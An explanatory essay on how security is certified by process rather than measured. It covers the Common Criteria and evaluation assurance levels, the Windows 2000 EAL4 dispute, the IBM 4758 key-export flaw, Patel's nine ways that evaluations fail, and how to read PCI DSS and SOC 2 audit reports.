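# Certifying process instead of measuring security: Common Criteria, compliance audits, maturity models and AI safety frameworks

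## Why security is certified by process

Security certification gives buyers and regulators grounds to trust a computer system that they cannot test for themselves. An outside examiner checks a product or an organisation against a written standard and issues a document with the result. For example, a company choosing between two firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between its own network and the internet, can compare prices and measure how much traffic each device handles. It cannot find out which one is harder to break into, because nobody publishes a figure for that and there is no agreement on what such a figure should measure. The vendors can offer a certificate, an audit report or perhaps a rating, but these documents mostly describe how people designed, built and ran the system.

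The buyer wants assurance. *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook on security engineering (2020), defines this as an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way. The estimate is rarely a number, partly because it applies only to a particular way of failing.

### Why security has no unit

Engineers can measure ordinary reliability as the mean time between failures, although the testing is expensive. Anderson's rule for large systems is that after *t* tests, the chance that the next test fails is about *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code and the scope of the testing. The mean time between failures is then about *t*/*k*, so it grows in proportion to the amount of testing. Reaching a million hours between failures therefore takes something like a million hours of testing.

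Measuring security by testing stops working once somebody is trying to make the system fail. Anderson imagines a product with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 10,000 hours a year finds ten of them. A defender who puts in ten thousand times as much work, 100,000,000 hours, finds 100,000 bugs but has only about a 10% chance of having found any given one of the attacker's ten, so the attacker still gets in. The example assumes that bugs are independent. Real bugs come in families, as Anderson points out, and a single change to a compiler can make a large share of them harmless. Even so, a vendor cannot use hours of testing to calculate how hard the product is to break.

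Security measurements can also become outdated when attackers change their methods. Physical security once seemed measurable in minutes. American standards for high-security locks, for example, require a lock to resist picking for a set time. But Anderson and Fuloria report in *Certification and Evaluation* that most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to open by "bumping", in which the intruder inserts a cut-down key, twists it slightly and taps it with a soft hammer. The standards did not cover bumping, so the rated time was a fair measure only of resistance to picking. Similarly, the ratings of some bank vaults are now wrong even though the vaults are no weaker, because a modern angle grinder can get through a vault rated for ten minutes in much less.

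Security would be hard to measure even if attackers never changed their methods. "Security is not a scalar", Anderson and Fuloria write, meaning that it can't be expressed as a single number. A system is secure against a stated threat, with respect to a stated goal. Their example is an encryption product for industrial control systems that keeps the signals secret but leaves the equipment open to attacks that stop it working. It doesn't protect what a control engineer mostly cares about, which is keeping the plant running. Similarly, one of the two firewalls might stand up better to an outsider and the other to an employee who has stolen an administrator's password, and there is no common scale for weighing one strength against the other.

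A firewall's record of no break-ins does not prove to a buyer that it is secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains that no observation can show that a system will avoid bad outcomes, although one successful attack shows that it won't. The owner of a secure system would see a year without incident, but so would the owner of a weak system that nobody had yet attacked. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which neither proves the password strong nor refutes anyone who calls it too weak.

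One way around the problem is to replace *Y* with a list of goals that an examiner can check, which is roughly what a security standard does. But an attacker may use a method that nobody considered when writing the list, so a firewall can meet every goal and still fail. The usual response is to add an item. Herley shows that no comparable evidence can justify removing one, because proving a safeguard unnecessary would mean finding a system that lacks it and is known to be secure. Lists of safeguards therefore tend to grow, and people have no good way to rank the items.

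Herley's argument applies only to claims with no end date. For example, a prediction that certified firewalls will suffer fewer break-ins than uncertified ones over the next twelve months can be proved wrong.

Researchers have nevertheless proposed many measures of security. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) lists measuring security among the most important open problems in security research, and mentions 28 metrics from a single industry body, the Center for Internet Security. *How to Quantify the Security Level of Embedded Systems?* (2021) reports that two earlier reviews found hardly any indicators with solid theory or data behind them, and many without an adequate description of their scale, unit or reference values. The *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024) from NIST, the US standards institute, is meant to help organisations develop and select their own measures. Such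 measures are useful within one organisation, but they don't give the firewall buyer a way to compare two products numerically.

### Four kinds of evidence

Even without a unit for measuring security, an examiner can still collect evidence about it. It helps to sort that evidence by what someone had to inspect to get it.

- Build evidence concerns how the developer designed, wrote and documented the system. For a firewall this might be the design documents, the records of code review and the procedure for delivering updates without tampering.
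- Control evidence concerns which safeguards are in place, in the product or in the organisation that runs it. An auditor might confirm that administrators log in with a second factor and that someone reads the logs.
- Attack evidence is what happened when testers tried to break in, including what they tried and how long they spent on it.
- Incident evidence is what went wrong in real use, such as breaches, newly discovered vulnerabilities and insurance claims.

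Process evidence consists of build evidence and control evidence. Attack evidence and incident evidence can support an outcome measure, which shows how well the system holds up, but only if someone recorded the effort or counted the failures. A test report with no findings supports very little if it doesn't record the testers' hours or skill.

The instruments a buyer encounters combine these kinds of evidence in different proportions. None is purely about process, and incident evidence is usually the smallest part. Under the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, laboratories work largely from build evidence, but they also test the product and look for ways to attack it. Compliance auditors check a list of controls, and some schemes also require a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in). Assessors who apply a maturity model rate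 how complete and well established an organisation's practices are. They rely almost entirely on build and control evidence, though they may look at how the organisation handled past incidents. AI developers' safety frameworks combine promises about process with tests of the models themselves.

Two certificates issued under the same standard can also rest on quite different amounts of attack testing. Anderson and Fuloria complain that certifiers too often check whether the developers followed a particular method and ticked the right boxes, and that the Common Criteria allow this.

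### From the Ware Report to the Common Criteria

The people who first set out to certify computer security wanted to quantify it. By 1967 the US Department of Defense and its contractors were buying more and more computers that many people could use at once from separate terminals, and locking the machine in a guarded room was no longer enough to protect it. A task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation delivered its findings in February 1970. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), now known as the Ware Report, described certification as measuring, testing and evaluating the effectiveness of a system's security controls. Ideally, certification would include a quantitative estimate of the probability that the system would inadvertently disclose classified information.

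The task force sketched the calculation. Examiners would list every piece of hardware and software on which security depended, work out how each could fail and how probable that was, and combine the results into a probability of compromise for the whole system. But nobody had the inputs this required. Ware wrote that it was "virtually impossible" to verify that a large software system was free of errors, and that certification was not yet a fully developed technique.

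So the task force also asked for technically competent people from outside both the design team and the operating agency to deliberately try to penetrate the system. It wanted the system certified at the design stage, again when the equipment was installed, and then periodically and after significant changes. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, observe that the main schemes descended from the report are all forms of design certification. Evaluators working under these schemes can vouch for the product but don't see how a particular buyer has set it up.

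The Defense Department issued its own standard, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983 and reissued it in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluations*. It sorted systems into classes instead of giving the probability that Ware's task force had hoped for. The classes ran from C1, which required little more than access controls, to A1, which required formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design. From class B2 upwards, evaluators also carried out rigorous penetration testing.

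National Security Agency staff evaluated products for the government, which would depend on the results, so they had good reason to be strict but little reason to work quickly. A vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the process, which then often took two or three years. Anderson says evaluated products were always obsolete. The market for them stayed small and their prices high.

European governments wrote a rival standard, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), partly to help their own defence contractors compete with American ones. Government laboratories did only the highest levels of evaluation. Vendors paid government-licensed commercial laboratories to do the rest. This was faster and open to more products, but it let vendors choose who evaluated them, which Anderson calls pernicious.

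After the Cold War the United States and its allies agreed to replace their national schemes with a single one, the Common Criteria, and did most of the work in 1994 and 1995. They adopted the European arrangement, in which vendors pay commercial laboratories to evaluate their products, along with a scale of evaluation assurance levels for the rigour of the examination. The Protection Profile, a reusable set of security requirements for one category of product, was new. The Orange Book had dealt almost entirely with keeping classified information secret. Under the Common Criteria anybody could propose a profile, and people wrote them for smartcards, voting machines and the transponders that register when a household's rubbish bin was last emptied.

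Protection Profiles partly solve the problem of units, because they give evaluators a stated threat to evaluate against. But the profile's writer chooses the threat, and the writer is often the industry whose products are being evaluated. British officials had decided by 2017 that the Common Criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for security, and the UK withdrew as a sponsor in 2019. According to Anderson, British policy moved further towards examining a firm's processes instead of its products.

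### The market for lemons

Buyers pay for certificates that leave out the figure they most want. The standard economic explanation comes from Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*, a paper about used cars. In Anderson and Fuloria's version, a town has 100 used cars for sale, of which 50 are reliable and worth $2,000 each and 50 are lemons worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but at that price the owner of a good car would rather keep it. The cars left on sale are then mostly lemons, and as buyers realise this, the price falls towards $1,000. Some people would still happily pay $2,000 for a good car, and some owners would accept that price, but the owners can't prove that their cars are good.

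In Akerlof's own example, no cars are sold at all, even though both sides could gain from the sale of every car. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car of quality *x* at *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*. If the price is 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. Buyers value that at 0.75, so they will not pay 1. Cutting the price does not help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then withdraw them too. At any price *p* up to 2, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which buyers value at 0.75*p*, less than the price.

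*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) applied this to security products to explain the common complaint that bad ones drive out good ones. The complaint is older than computers. An 1853 book on locksmithing defended publishing the trade's secrets, arguing that burglars already knew them and only the locksmiths' customers did not.

Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, licensing and certification. A guarantee moves the risk onto the seller. A certificate is supposed to give the buyer some of the seller's knowledge. Anderson and Fuloria explain that it can do this only if earning it costs the maker of a good product less than it costs the maker of a bad one. If a careless vendor can earn it just as cheaply, buyers cannot use it to tell good products from bad.

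The comparison with used cars slightly understates the problem in security. Someone who has driven a car for a year has a fair idea whether it is a lemon. A firewall vendor is in a weaker position, because Herley's argument applies to vendors too. They may know of flaws in their product, but they cannot know that there are no others. They do know how their engineers designed it, which tests they ran and what they fixed. An evaluator can report only what somebody knows, which is probably a large part of why certificates are full of process evidence.

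AI developers now publish safety frameworks, which set out their policies for identifying, testing and limiting severe risks from their models. Outside auditors have started to examine how those developers work. Can a reader infer from such documents how a model will behave in use, and does experience with security certificates help answer that question?

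## Reading a Common Criteria certificate

A Common Criteria certificate means only that an accredited laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against the vendor's written claims, and that a national authority reviewed the laboratory's work. A firewall buyer can't tell from the certificate alone which version, configuration or claims were examined. Those details are in public documents that few buyers open.

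### From Security Target to certificate

Most writing about the Common Criteria treats the evaluation itself as a black box. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes it from the inside, having evaluated network and server products at an accredited American laboratory between about 2019 and 2021. An evaluation runs roughly like this:

1. The vendor, or a consultant working for the vendor, writes the Security Target. It marks out the "target of evaluation", which is the part of the product that the laboratory will examine. It also lists the security functions that the vendor claims and the conditions under which the claims hold.
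2. The vendor assembles the evidence. This includes a specification of the product's security interfaces, records that identify the exact build and instructions for administrators. Higher levels also call for design documents and source code.
3. The laboratory checks that the Security Target is sound and that it matches any Protection Profile the vendor claims to meet. Evaluators then unpack the product and follow the vendor's own instructions until they reach the "evaluated configuration", the exact set-up that the certificate will cover.
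4. The evaluators test whether the product behaves as claimed, look for vulnerabilities and try to exploit them. A companion standard, the Common Evaluation Methodology, divides the work into individual checks that they must carry out and document.
5. The laboratory writes an Evaluation Technical Report for the national scheme, whose validators review the work. The scheme issues the certificate and publishes the Security Target with a shorter certification report. The technical report stays unpublished.

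An evaluation takes months or years and often costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Security Target determines most of the evaluation, because evaluators check whether a device matches its documents. If the vendor leaves a function out of the Security Target, evaluators don't examine it, even if customers use it every day. Patel adds that marketing staff sometimes push for the widest possible boundary, while consultants may seek the smallest claim that a laboratory can evaluate.

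### What the seven levels grade

Many certificates carry an evaluation assurance level (EAL). Common Criteria (2022) defines seven levels, each a fixed package of evidence the vendor must supply and checks the evaluator must make. The last column of the table shows how deep the vulnerability analysis goes, on the standard's five-step scale.

| Level | Official name | What it adds | Vulnerability analysis |
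|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | An interface specification, a review of the user guidance and independent tests, all feasible without the developer's help | 1 |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | A basic design, the developer's own test results and secure delivery | 2 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage and security controls at the development site | 2 |
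| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A more detailed design and some examination of source code | 3 |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | A design in a structured notation and checks on how well the code is organised | 4 |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of the security policy and a closer look at the source code | 5 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical description of the design and the fullest independent testing | 5 |

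The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) indicates how closely the evaluators examined the vendor's claims, which the vendor chooses separately. Suppose one firewall has EAL4 for a Security Target that covers only administrator logins and audit logs, and another has EAL2 for one that also covers traffic filtering and encrypted remote management. The evaluators looked harder at the first firewall, but they never examined its filtering. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro gives the example of a customer who needs software that always paints the screen black, and a vendor who could earn EAL4 for a program that reliably paints it red.

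Higher levels bring some extra evidence about resistance to attack because the vulnerability analysis deepens, though not at every step. Moving from EAL2 to EAL3, for example, adds test coverage and development controls but leaves the vulnerability analysis unchanged.

A plus sign, as in "EAL4+", means that the vendor took on at least one requirement beyond those in the package. The addition may have nothing to do with resisting attack. The plus in the EAL4+ rating of Microsoft's Windows 2000, for instance, came from a requirement for procedures to track and correct reported flaws.

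The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, warned buyers against judging a product's robustness by its EAL alone. Route Fifty's 2007 article *Under attack* quotes the warning and reports that the scheme had validated 186 products. Of these, 176 were at EAL2, EAL3 or EAL4, and only two were at EAL7.

### Windows 2000 in four steps

In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had reached EAL4. Microsoft (2002) told customers that the laboratory, run by the contractor SAIC, "conducts rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level". Customers could compare that description with two public documents, SAIC's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) and NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002). SAIC both prepared the Security Target for Microsoft and evaluated the product against it.

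The reader should look first for the evaluated version. For Windows 2000, that was Professional, Server or Advanced Server with Service Pack 3 and one named hotfix, running on any of eight listed models of Compaq and Dell computers. A company that ran Service Pack 2, or that installed a later service pack, was running a version SAIC hadn't evaluated.

SAIC set the boundary of the evaluation to include the core of the operating system, the directory of user accounts, file encryption and encrypted network connections. It excluded e-mail services, web-based applications, firewall functions and the service that issues digital certificates. A company that bought Windows 2000 to run a public website would have relied on software outside the evaluation.

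The assumptions about users and the network narrowed the claim further. SAIC assumed that administrators were competent and not hostile, and that users would cooperate "in a benign environment". It also assumed that every other system on the network was under the same management and followed the same security rules, which ruled out an ordinary internet connection. NIAP also wrote of a "relatively benign environment", but it expected that users might try to get around the controls. A buyer worried about dishonest employees would have had to notice this difference and ask which description the tests reflected.

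The last step is to find what the evaluation left to the environment. In this case it left little to other software, because SAIC treated the system as self-contained. Customers had to install it correctly, protect the machines physically and keep passwords safe, and SAIC assumed that somebody had secured the cables and network equipment. Microsoft's *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security* made the administrator responsible for ensuring these conditions were met. An evaluation can leave much more to the environment. In Patel's example, a vendor declares that a company's separate directory service will handle logins, so the laboratory takes login security as given and doesn't test it.

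A claim of conformance to a Protection Profile also needs checking. Windows 2000 conformed to the Controlled Access Protection Profile, although its Security Target lacked two of the profile's requirements. One was a filter for choosing which events to record. NIAP decided that this filter was meant as an alternative to searching the full log afterwards, and that the standard's format had no way to express "either/or". The other was a test of the underlying hardware. The vendor and the laboratory argued that it didn't apply because the hardware was inside the boundary, and NIAP agreed after what it called considerable discussion. Both decisions look reasonable, but they appear only in the appendix to the validation report.

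The Security Target also set how strong an attacker the system had to resist. SAIC had to establish that it resisted attackers with "low attack potential", a grade based on the time, skill and equipment an attack requires.

### The argument over what EAL4 proved

Shapiro, an operating-system researcher at Johns Hopkins University, concluded that the certificate confirmed how inadequate Windows security was. His main evidence was the Protection Profile, which was meant for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" and for protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to break in. He wrote that this meant keeping the machine off the internet, not running e-mail, and installing software only from sources the customer could trust completely. He acknowledged that no more complete standard profile for operating systems existed at the time and that commercial Unix-based systems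 were no better.

He was also scathing about EAL4, which in his view meant a lot of paperwork about the development process and essentially no inspection of the code. He compared it to an accounting audit in which the auditor confirms that all the papers are there but never checks the numbers.

Jarvis (2004) replied in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that this was false. EAL4 requires the evaluator to examine a subset of the code, and the methodology advises including complex parts and parts where the design documents have raised doubts. If the first sample causes concern, the evaluator should keep sampling. Evaluators also visit the development site to see whether the vendor follows its documented procedures.

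Jarvis is right about the code. The Windows 2000 Security Target required Microsoft to hand over a selected part of it, and SAIC to check that this part accurately implemented the claimed functions. "Exhaustive" is therefore a poor description of the work, but outsiders can't tell how far the examination fell short because NIAP's report gives no figure for how much code SAIC read.

Shapiro (2002) had described EAL4 more favourably in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a mailing-list post from a few days after the announcement, which called the gap between EAL3 and EAL4 significant. At EAL3 a vendor basically has to show that it has a systematic quality process and uses it. At EAL4 evaluators also read the design documents and check whether they address the requirements, so the vendor must at least have a design.

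The two hardly disagree on the threat. Jarvis accepted that the profile's requirements were not enough for a computer on the internet, and pointed out that they derived from a class in the 1985 edition of the Orange Book. He blamed readers who compare products by their EALs without opening the Security Target. That is a fair criticism of specialists, but reading a Security Target is a lot to expect of an ordinary customer. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) said more briefly that the certificate showed Windows 2000 was "securable", which is different from secure.

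Other defenders emphasize the effect on vendors. In *Mary Ann Davidson*, a 2007 GCN interview, Oracle's chief security officer argued that every vendor asks customers to trust its product, and that a third-party check is worth more than an unproven claim. She also liked the graduated levels, because few vendors could meet a single all-or-nothing standard. A vendor can start at a low level and improve its development process over time, because each higher level opens more of that process to evaluators.

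Davidson was defending the Common Criteria in general, and her argument works best as a case for build evidence. Evaluation may well make a vendor write down and repeat good practices. Shapiro told Route Fifty that same year that nobody knew whether those were the practices that prevent break-ins, because the scheme had no feedback from how products performed in use to the process it required. He still thought evaluation had some benefit, though not enough to justify the cost.

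### A certified box with uncertified software

Windows 2000's boundary left out services that some customers never used. A boundary can also leave out the software that protects what customers bought the product to protect, as happened with the IBM 4758, a card that fits inside a computer and stores cryptographic keys for banks. The card was certified under FIPS 140, a separate American standard for cryptographic equipment, but a buyer had to read the certificate in the same way.

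Anyone trying to open the card had to get past layers of tamper-detecting mesh, epoxy, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. According to IBM, the hardware and its foundational software received the world's first validation at Level 4, the top level, in November 1998. NIST's *Certificate #121*, for a version that included an operating-system layer, lists Level 3 overall and Level 4 for physical security. The evaluators did not examine the Common Cryptographic Architecture, the banking software that IBM supplied free with the card and that controlled who could export which keys.

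Murdoch and colleagues explain how an attacker could extract the keys without touching the casing. The valuable keys were 112 bits long, made up of two 56-bit halves. The software let them leave the card only when encrypted under another 112-bit key, because an attacker can find a 56-bit key by trying every possibility. But to work with older equipment, the software also handled 56-bit keys, which the encryption method treats as 112-bit keys with two identical halves.

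The attacker had the card generate two of these weak keys, found both by brute force, and combined half of one with half of the other. The software did not tie the halves of a key together, so it accepted the result as a full-strength key. The attacker, who knew both halves, could then export the bank's real keys under this key and decrypt them.

*Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (Levy, 2001) relayed the finders' summary of their attack to a security mailing list. The attack needed one insider with the right permission, about 20 minutes with the card, a $995 circuit board and two days of computing. The main purpose of the card's software was to stop any single employee from extracting a key.

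IBM replied that the attack would be infeasible in a realistic installation, where other precautions would stop an insider, and that the card's certification "remains unaffected", according to the University of Cambridge's page of the same title (2001). The people who found the attack agreed about the certification, since they had broken only the banking software, which nobody had certified. They complained that IBM's marketing of the hardware validation hid the lack of any validation for that software, so that only a very knowledgeable buyer would understand the difference. IBM released a corrected version in February 2002.

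### Patel's nine kinds of failure

Patel sorts the ways in which evaluations go wrong into nine classes, in the order in which they tend to arise:

1. **Scoping:** the boundary takes in parts that the vendor can't document, or leaves out parts that customers rely on.
2. **Profile conformance:** the vendor claims a Protection Profile that the product can't meet. For example, the profile may require local storage for audit logs on a device that has none.
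3. **Requirement coverage:** the product does not behave as claimed. The Security Target might list twelve encryption options where the evaluator finds nine.
4. **Assurance evidence:** the records don't support the verdict. If a device correctly refuses a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the captured traffic shows that the connection closed but not why.
5. **Cryptography:** the vendor can't account for the components it bought in. Testing a random-number source can also require more raw data than the device can store.
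6. **Test coverage:** the tests exercise less of the product than the certificate implies.
7. **Vulnerability analysis:** evaluators search within tight limits, and buyers imagine something much more thorough.
8. **Operational guidance:** the instructions don't lead to the evaluated configuration. Evaluators who already hold the Security Target and the test plan sometimes have to reset the device to its factory settings and start again.
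9. **Drift:** the product and the way customers run it change after certification.

The list draws on public records and one evaluator's experience at one laboratory, and Patel makes no claim about how often each failure occurs. Vendors could prevent most of the failures by preparing better, but Patel treats vulnerability analysis and drift as exceptions because they follow from the way the Common Criteria works. These two and thin test coverage are also the hardest for a buyer to see, since a product can pass every check and still have all three.

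Evaluators test less thoroughly where testing is awkward, but the certificate records a pass either way. A network device may have to act as a server, which waits for connections, and as a client, which opens them. The server side is easy to test because the evaluator's own computer starts each connection and can vary it at will. The client side is harder because the device starts the connection and may offer no way to control the details. Patel sometimes had to copy the testing tools onto the device.

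Some requirements concern what the device does when something breaks, such as refusing to start after a failed self-test. Evaluators often can't cause the fault from outside, so the vendor supplies a modified build in which they can, and the product they test differs slightly from the one on sale. Evaluators also tend to test requirements one at a time. They may check that a device can resume an interrupted session and that it rejects a revoked digital certificate, but not that it rejects a revoked certificate when resuming a session.

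Under an EAL, the vendor writes the test plan, and evaluators measure coverage against the vendor's specification. Certification reports sometimes show where testing was lighter. For example, according to NIAP's report on Windows 2000, SAIC ran Microsoft's automated tests on all five installed configurations but ran each manual test on only one.

Buyers are likely to overestimate vulnerability analysis most of all. In evaluations based on Protection Profiles, the standard requires evaluators to search public sources for known vulnerabilities, work out which might apply and try to exploit those. Evaluators assume an attacker with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge, while buyers may picture skilled attackers spending weeks on the product. A product that guards government secrets will probably attract more capable attackers than evaluators assume.

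The search for known flaws also relies on component names, so if a device contains an old encryption library that the vendor hasn't disclosed, the evaluators won't look up that library's flaws. Beyond this search, the depth of the work depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time, because no methodology can prescribe the steps for finding an unknown flaw.

A higher level reduces this problem but does not remove it. Researchers found ROCA, a weakness that let attackers work out secret RSA keys, in chips certified at high assurance levels as resistant to attackers with high attack potential. Patel, who has less hands-on experience with vulnerability analysis than with the other classes, still thinks the basic search is worthwhile because it catches known flaws and simple mistakes if the vendor provides an honest list of components. A buyer who faces stronger attackers should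 pay for deeper testing separately.

### Patching or staying certified

Suppose the firewall buyer chooses a certified product, and six months later the vendor releases a patch for a serious flaw. Once the buyer installs the patch, the firewall is no longer the version that the laboratory evaluated. The certificate still applies if the buyer waits, but the firewall keeps a flaw that attackers now know about. Patching is the safer choice for most organisations, but the decision may be harder for those that must use certified products.

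The schemes can extend a certificate to minor updates through a procedure called assurance continuity. Patel objects that it moves much more slowly than attackers do. Some customers therefore install patches that the certificate doesn't cover, while others stay on the certified version and remain exposed. Route Fifty described buyers in 2007 facing a similar choice before purchase, between an evaluated product that was already out of date and a current one that nobody had evaluated. NIAP's director called the length of evaluations a huge problem, although the scheme had begun to let vendors submit only the changes in a new release.

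Certificates can also remain valid many years after the conditions they describe have changed. The sec-certs database entry *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886* lists validity dates from October 2002 to September 2012, so the certificate was formally valid for nearly ten years for a version fixed at one service pack and one hotfix.

Customers' own changes can also take a product out of its evaluated configuration, without any warning. An administrator may turn on an old encryption method so that one ageing machine can connect, or change a setting to trace a fault and forget to change it back. Many administrators never set up the evaluated configuration at all, because the instructions are in a separate Common Criteria supplement that they don't know exists. Patel proposes a command that shows whether the device is currently in the evaluated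 configuration. Cryptographic modules have had a similar indicator for years. Until firewalls have one, a buyer has to check the version number and settings against the certification documents by hand, and again after each change.

### From levels to exact conformance

The US scheme has since dropped EALs. A vendor there must now meet every requirement in the Protection Profile for its type of product and may not add others. NIAP publishes the test activities that the laboratory will carry out for each requirement.

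Patel presents the change as a trade in which the scheme gave up graded depth to make products easier to compare. Under the old system, two firewalls could both hold EAL4 for different lists of claims, so the shared grade did not make them comparable. Exact conformance holds all certified firewalls to the same list and the same tests. But because every product gets the same basic vulnerability analysis, a vendor whose product could withstand a much stronger attacker cannot show it through the certificate.

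The international standard later incorporated this practice in CC:2022, its first major revision since 2017. The revision made exact conformance an official type of claim and added a new part on how to write test activities for particular kinds of product. It moved the EALs into another new part, alongside other ready-made packages of requirements. It also allowed evaluators to apply different degrees of scrutiny to different parts of a product in the same evaluation. ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) has replaced the 2022 edition of the part containing the EALs and keeps all seven.

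Much of the world still uses Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), and Europe has its own certification framework. A buyer may therefore find one firewall with an EAL and another with a US certificate that has none. The missing level doesn't mean the product is weaker. To compare the two, the buyer has to read both Security Targets to see which functions each laboratory examined and what kind of attacker it assumed.

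Both approaches need a product that doesn't change while a laboratory examines it and whose functions the vendor can list. Patel doubts that this will work for cloud services, which the supplier may change every day and which have no evaluated configuration for the customer to set up. A vendor also can't list the behaviour a machine-learning component learns in training as it would list encryption options, and every change to the trained weights creates a new version. Patel considers it an open problem what a security requirement for such a component should state.

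## Reading a compliance audit

A compliance auditor checks an organisation against a list of controls, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory examines a product. Suppose the firewall buyer also wants to outsource the company's payroll. The payroll provider will probably offer an audit report that covers, for example, whether its managers close the accounts of people who leave and whether its engineers install patches on time.

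A compliance audit is in one way better evidence than a product certificate, because the auditor can look at the settings in use. But the auditor sees only part of the organisation, for a short time, and often works from a sample of its records.

### PCI DSS: a fixed list

Companies that accept payment cards follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the leading card brands set up to reduce fraud. It has twelve main requirements, ranging from firewalls and passwords to staff policies, each divided into many smaller ones. The card brands and the banks that handle merchants' card payments decide which companies must prove that they comply. Some companies assess themselves with a questionnaire, while others undergo a full assessment. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) sets out how the assessor should carry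 out a full assessment.

The company must first establish the scope, which covers every person, process and system that stores, processes or transmits card data, along with anything that could affect their security, such as the server that checks administrators' logins. A company can shrink the scope through segmentation, which means isolating the card systems from the rest of its network. Segmentation is optional, but without it the whole network is in scope. A machine can be left out only if an attacker who took it over would still be unable to affect the security of card data. The assessor must independently confirm the scope and verify that the segmentation is adequate.

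The assessor then examines documents, settings and logs, watches staff and systems at work, and interviews people. The assessor may check only a sample of the servers or shops, but must cover all the requirements. The assessor must choose the sample without influence from the company, include every type of system, and pick different items each year. The sample can be smaller if the company runs all its machines in one standard way, but the assessor should enlarge it if the machines turn out to be less uniform.

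Some requirements call for regular work, such as a vulnerability scan every three months. A company that has been assessed before must show at least four scans from the past year. A company facing the requirement for the first time needs only its latest scan and written procedures for continuing to scan, so a first assessment is weaker evidence about the past year than a later one.

Companies also have some room to depart from the list. A company with a legitimate technical or business reason for not meeting a requirement as written may use a "compensating control", which reduces the same risk in another way. A company with strong risk management may also meet the aim of a requirement by its own method, but the assessor then has to devise the tests.

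The results go into a detailed Report on Compliance, which companies usually keep confidential, and a short Attestation of Compliance, which they can share. A control that the company plans to install next month counts as missing. But if the assessor finds gaps, the company can fix them, have the assessor check again and submit an updated report. A clean attestation therefore doesn't show whether the controls were in place when the assessor arrived. Verizon, an American telecoms company that employs PCI DSS assessors, writes in its *2017 Payment Security Report* (2017) that a pass means only that the assessor found no evidence of non-compliance during the assessment, which typically lasts a week or two.

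### SOC 2: an accountant's opinion

The payroll provider is more likely to offer a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. An accounting firm produces it under standards from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The provider writes the description of its own system and chooses which of five subjects the report covers: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

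PCI DSS specifies the controls a company must have, but the SOC 2 criteria mostly set aims, and the provider chooses controls to meet them. For example, one provider might review its staff's access rights every month and another once a year. Both could receive a favourable opinion if the auditor accepted that each control suited the aim. The description and the list of controls in a SOC 2 report therefore matter about as much as the Security Target does in a product evaluation.

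A Type 1 report covers whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. For example, to test whether leavers' accounts are closed on time, a Type 2 auditor might pick some names from the list of everyone who left during the year and compare each person's last day with the day the account closed. A Type 1 auditor could approve the same control without checking whether it was followed throughout the year.

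According to the Journal of Accountancy, the report contains a description of the system, a written assertion by management, the accountant's opinion and, if the accountant tested how the controls operated, the tests and their results. The opinion in a Type 2 report has a set form. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), the auditor reports on whether the controls gave "reasonable assurance" that the provider met its service commitments and system requirements. Reasonable assurance is a high standard of confidence but not a guarantee, and it applies to commitments the provider made.

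An auditor who is satisfied gives an unqualified opinion. A qualified opinion means the auditor was satisfied except on stated points, and an adverse opinion means the problems were too serious and widespread for a qualified one. An auditor who can't get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion. The AICPA's *Illustrative Service Auditor’s Report for a Type 2 Examination* includes model wording for this, so a document with "SOC 2" on the cover may contain no assurance.

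ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard that many companies outside the United States use, certifies a management system. The company sets the system's boundary, assesses its own risks, decides how to treat them, and explains in a Statement of Applicability which controls from the standard's catalogue it has adopted or left out. A certification body reviews the documents and then checks whether the company follows them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with lighter audits in between. It shows that the company has an organised way of deciding how to handle security risks, but a customer needs the Statement of Applicability to find out what the company decided.

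### Five checks

The customer should first check the audit's scope, which may be partly stated on the title page. ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), for example, concerns controls relevant to security at a British IT services company. A customer worried about outages would need other evidence, because availability is a separate subject. The customer should also check that the system description includes the service on offer. For payment cards, the PCI Security Standards Council similarly warns that a supplier's place on a card brand's list of compliant providers is not sufficient evidence that its assessment covered the requirements the customer relies on.

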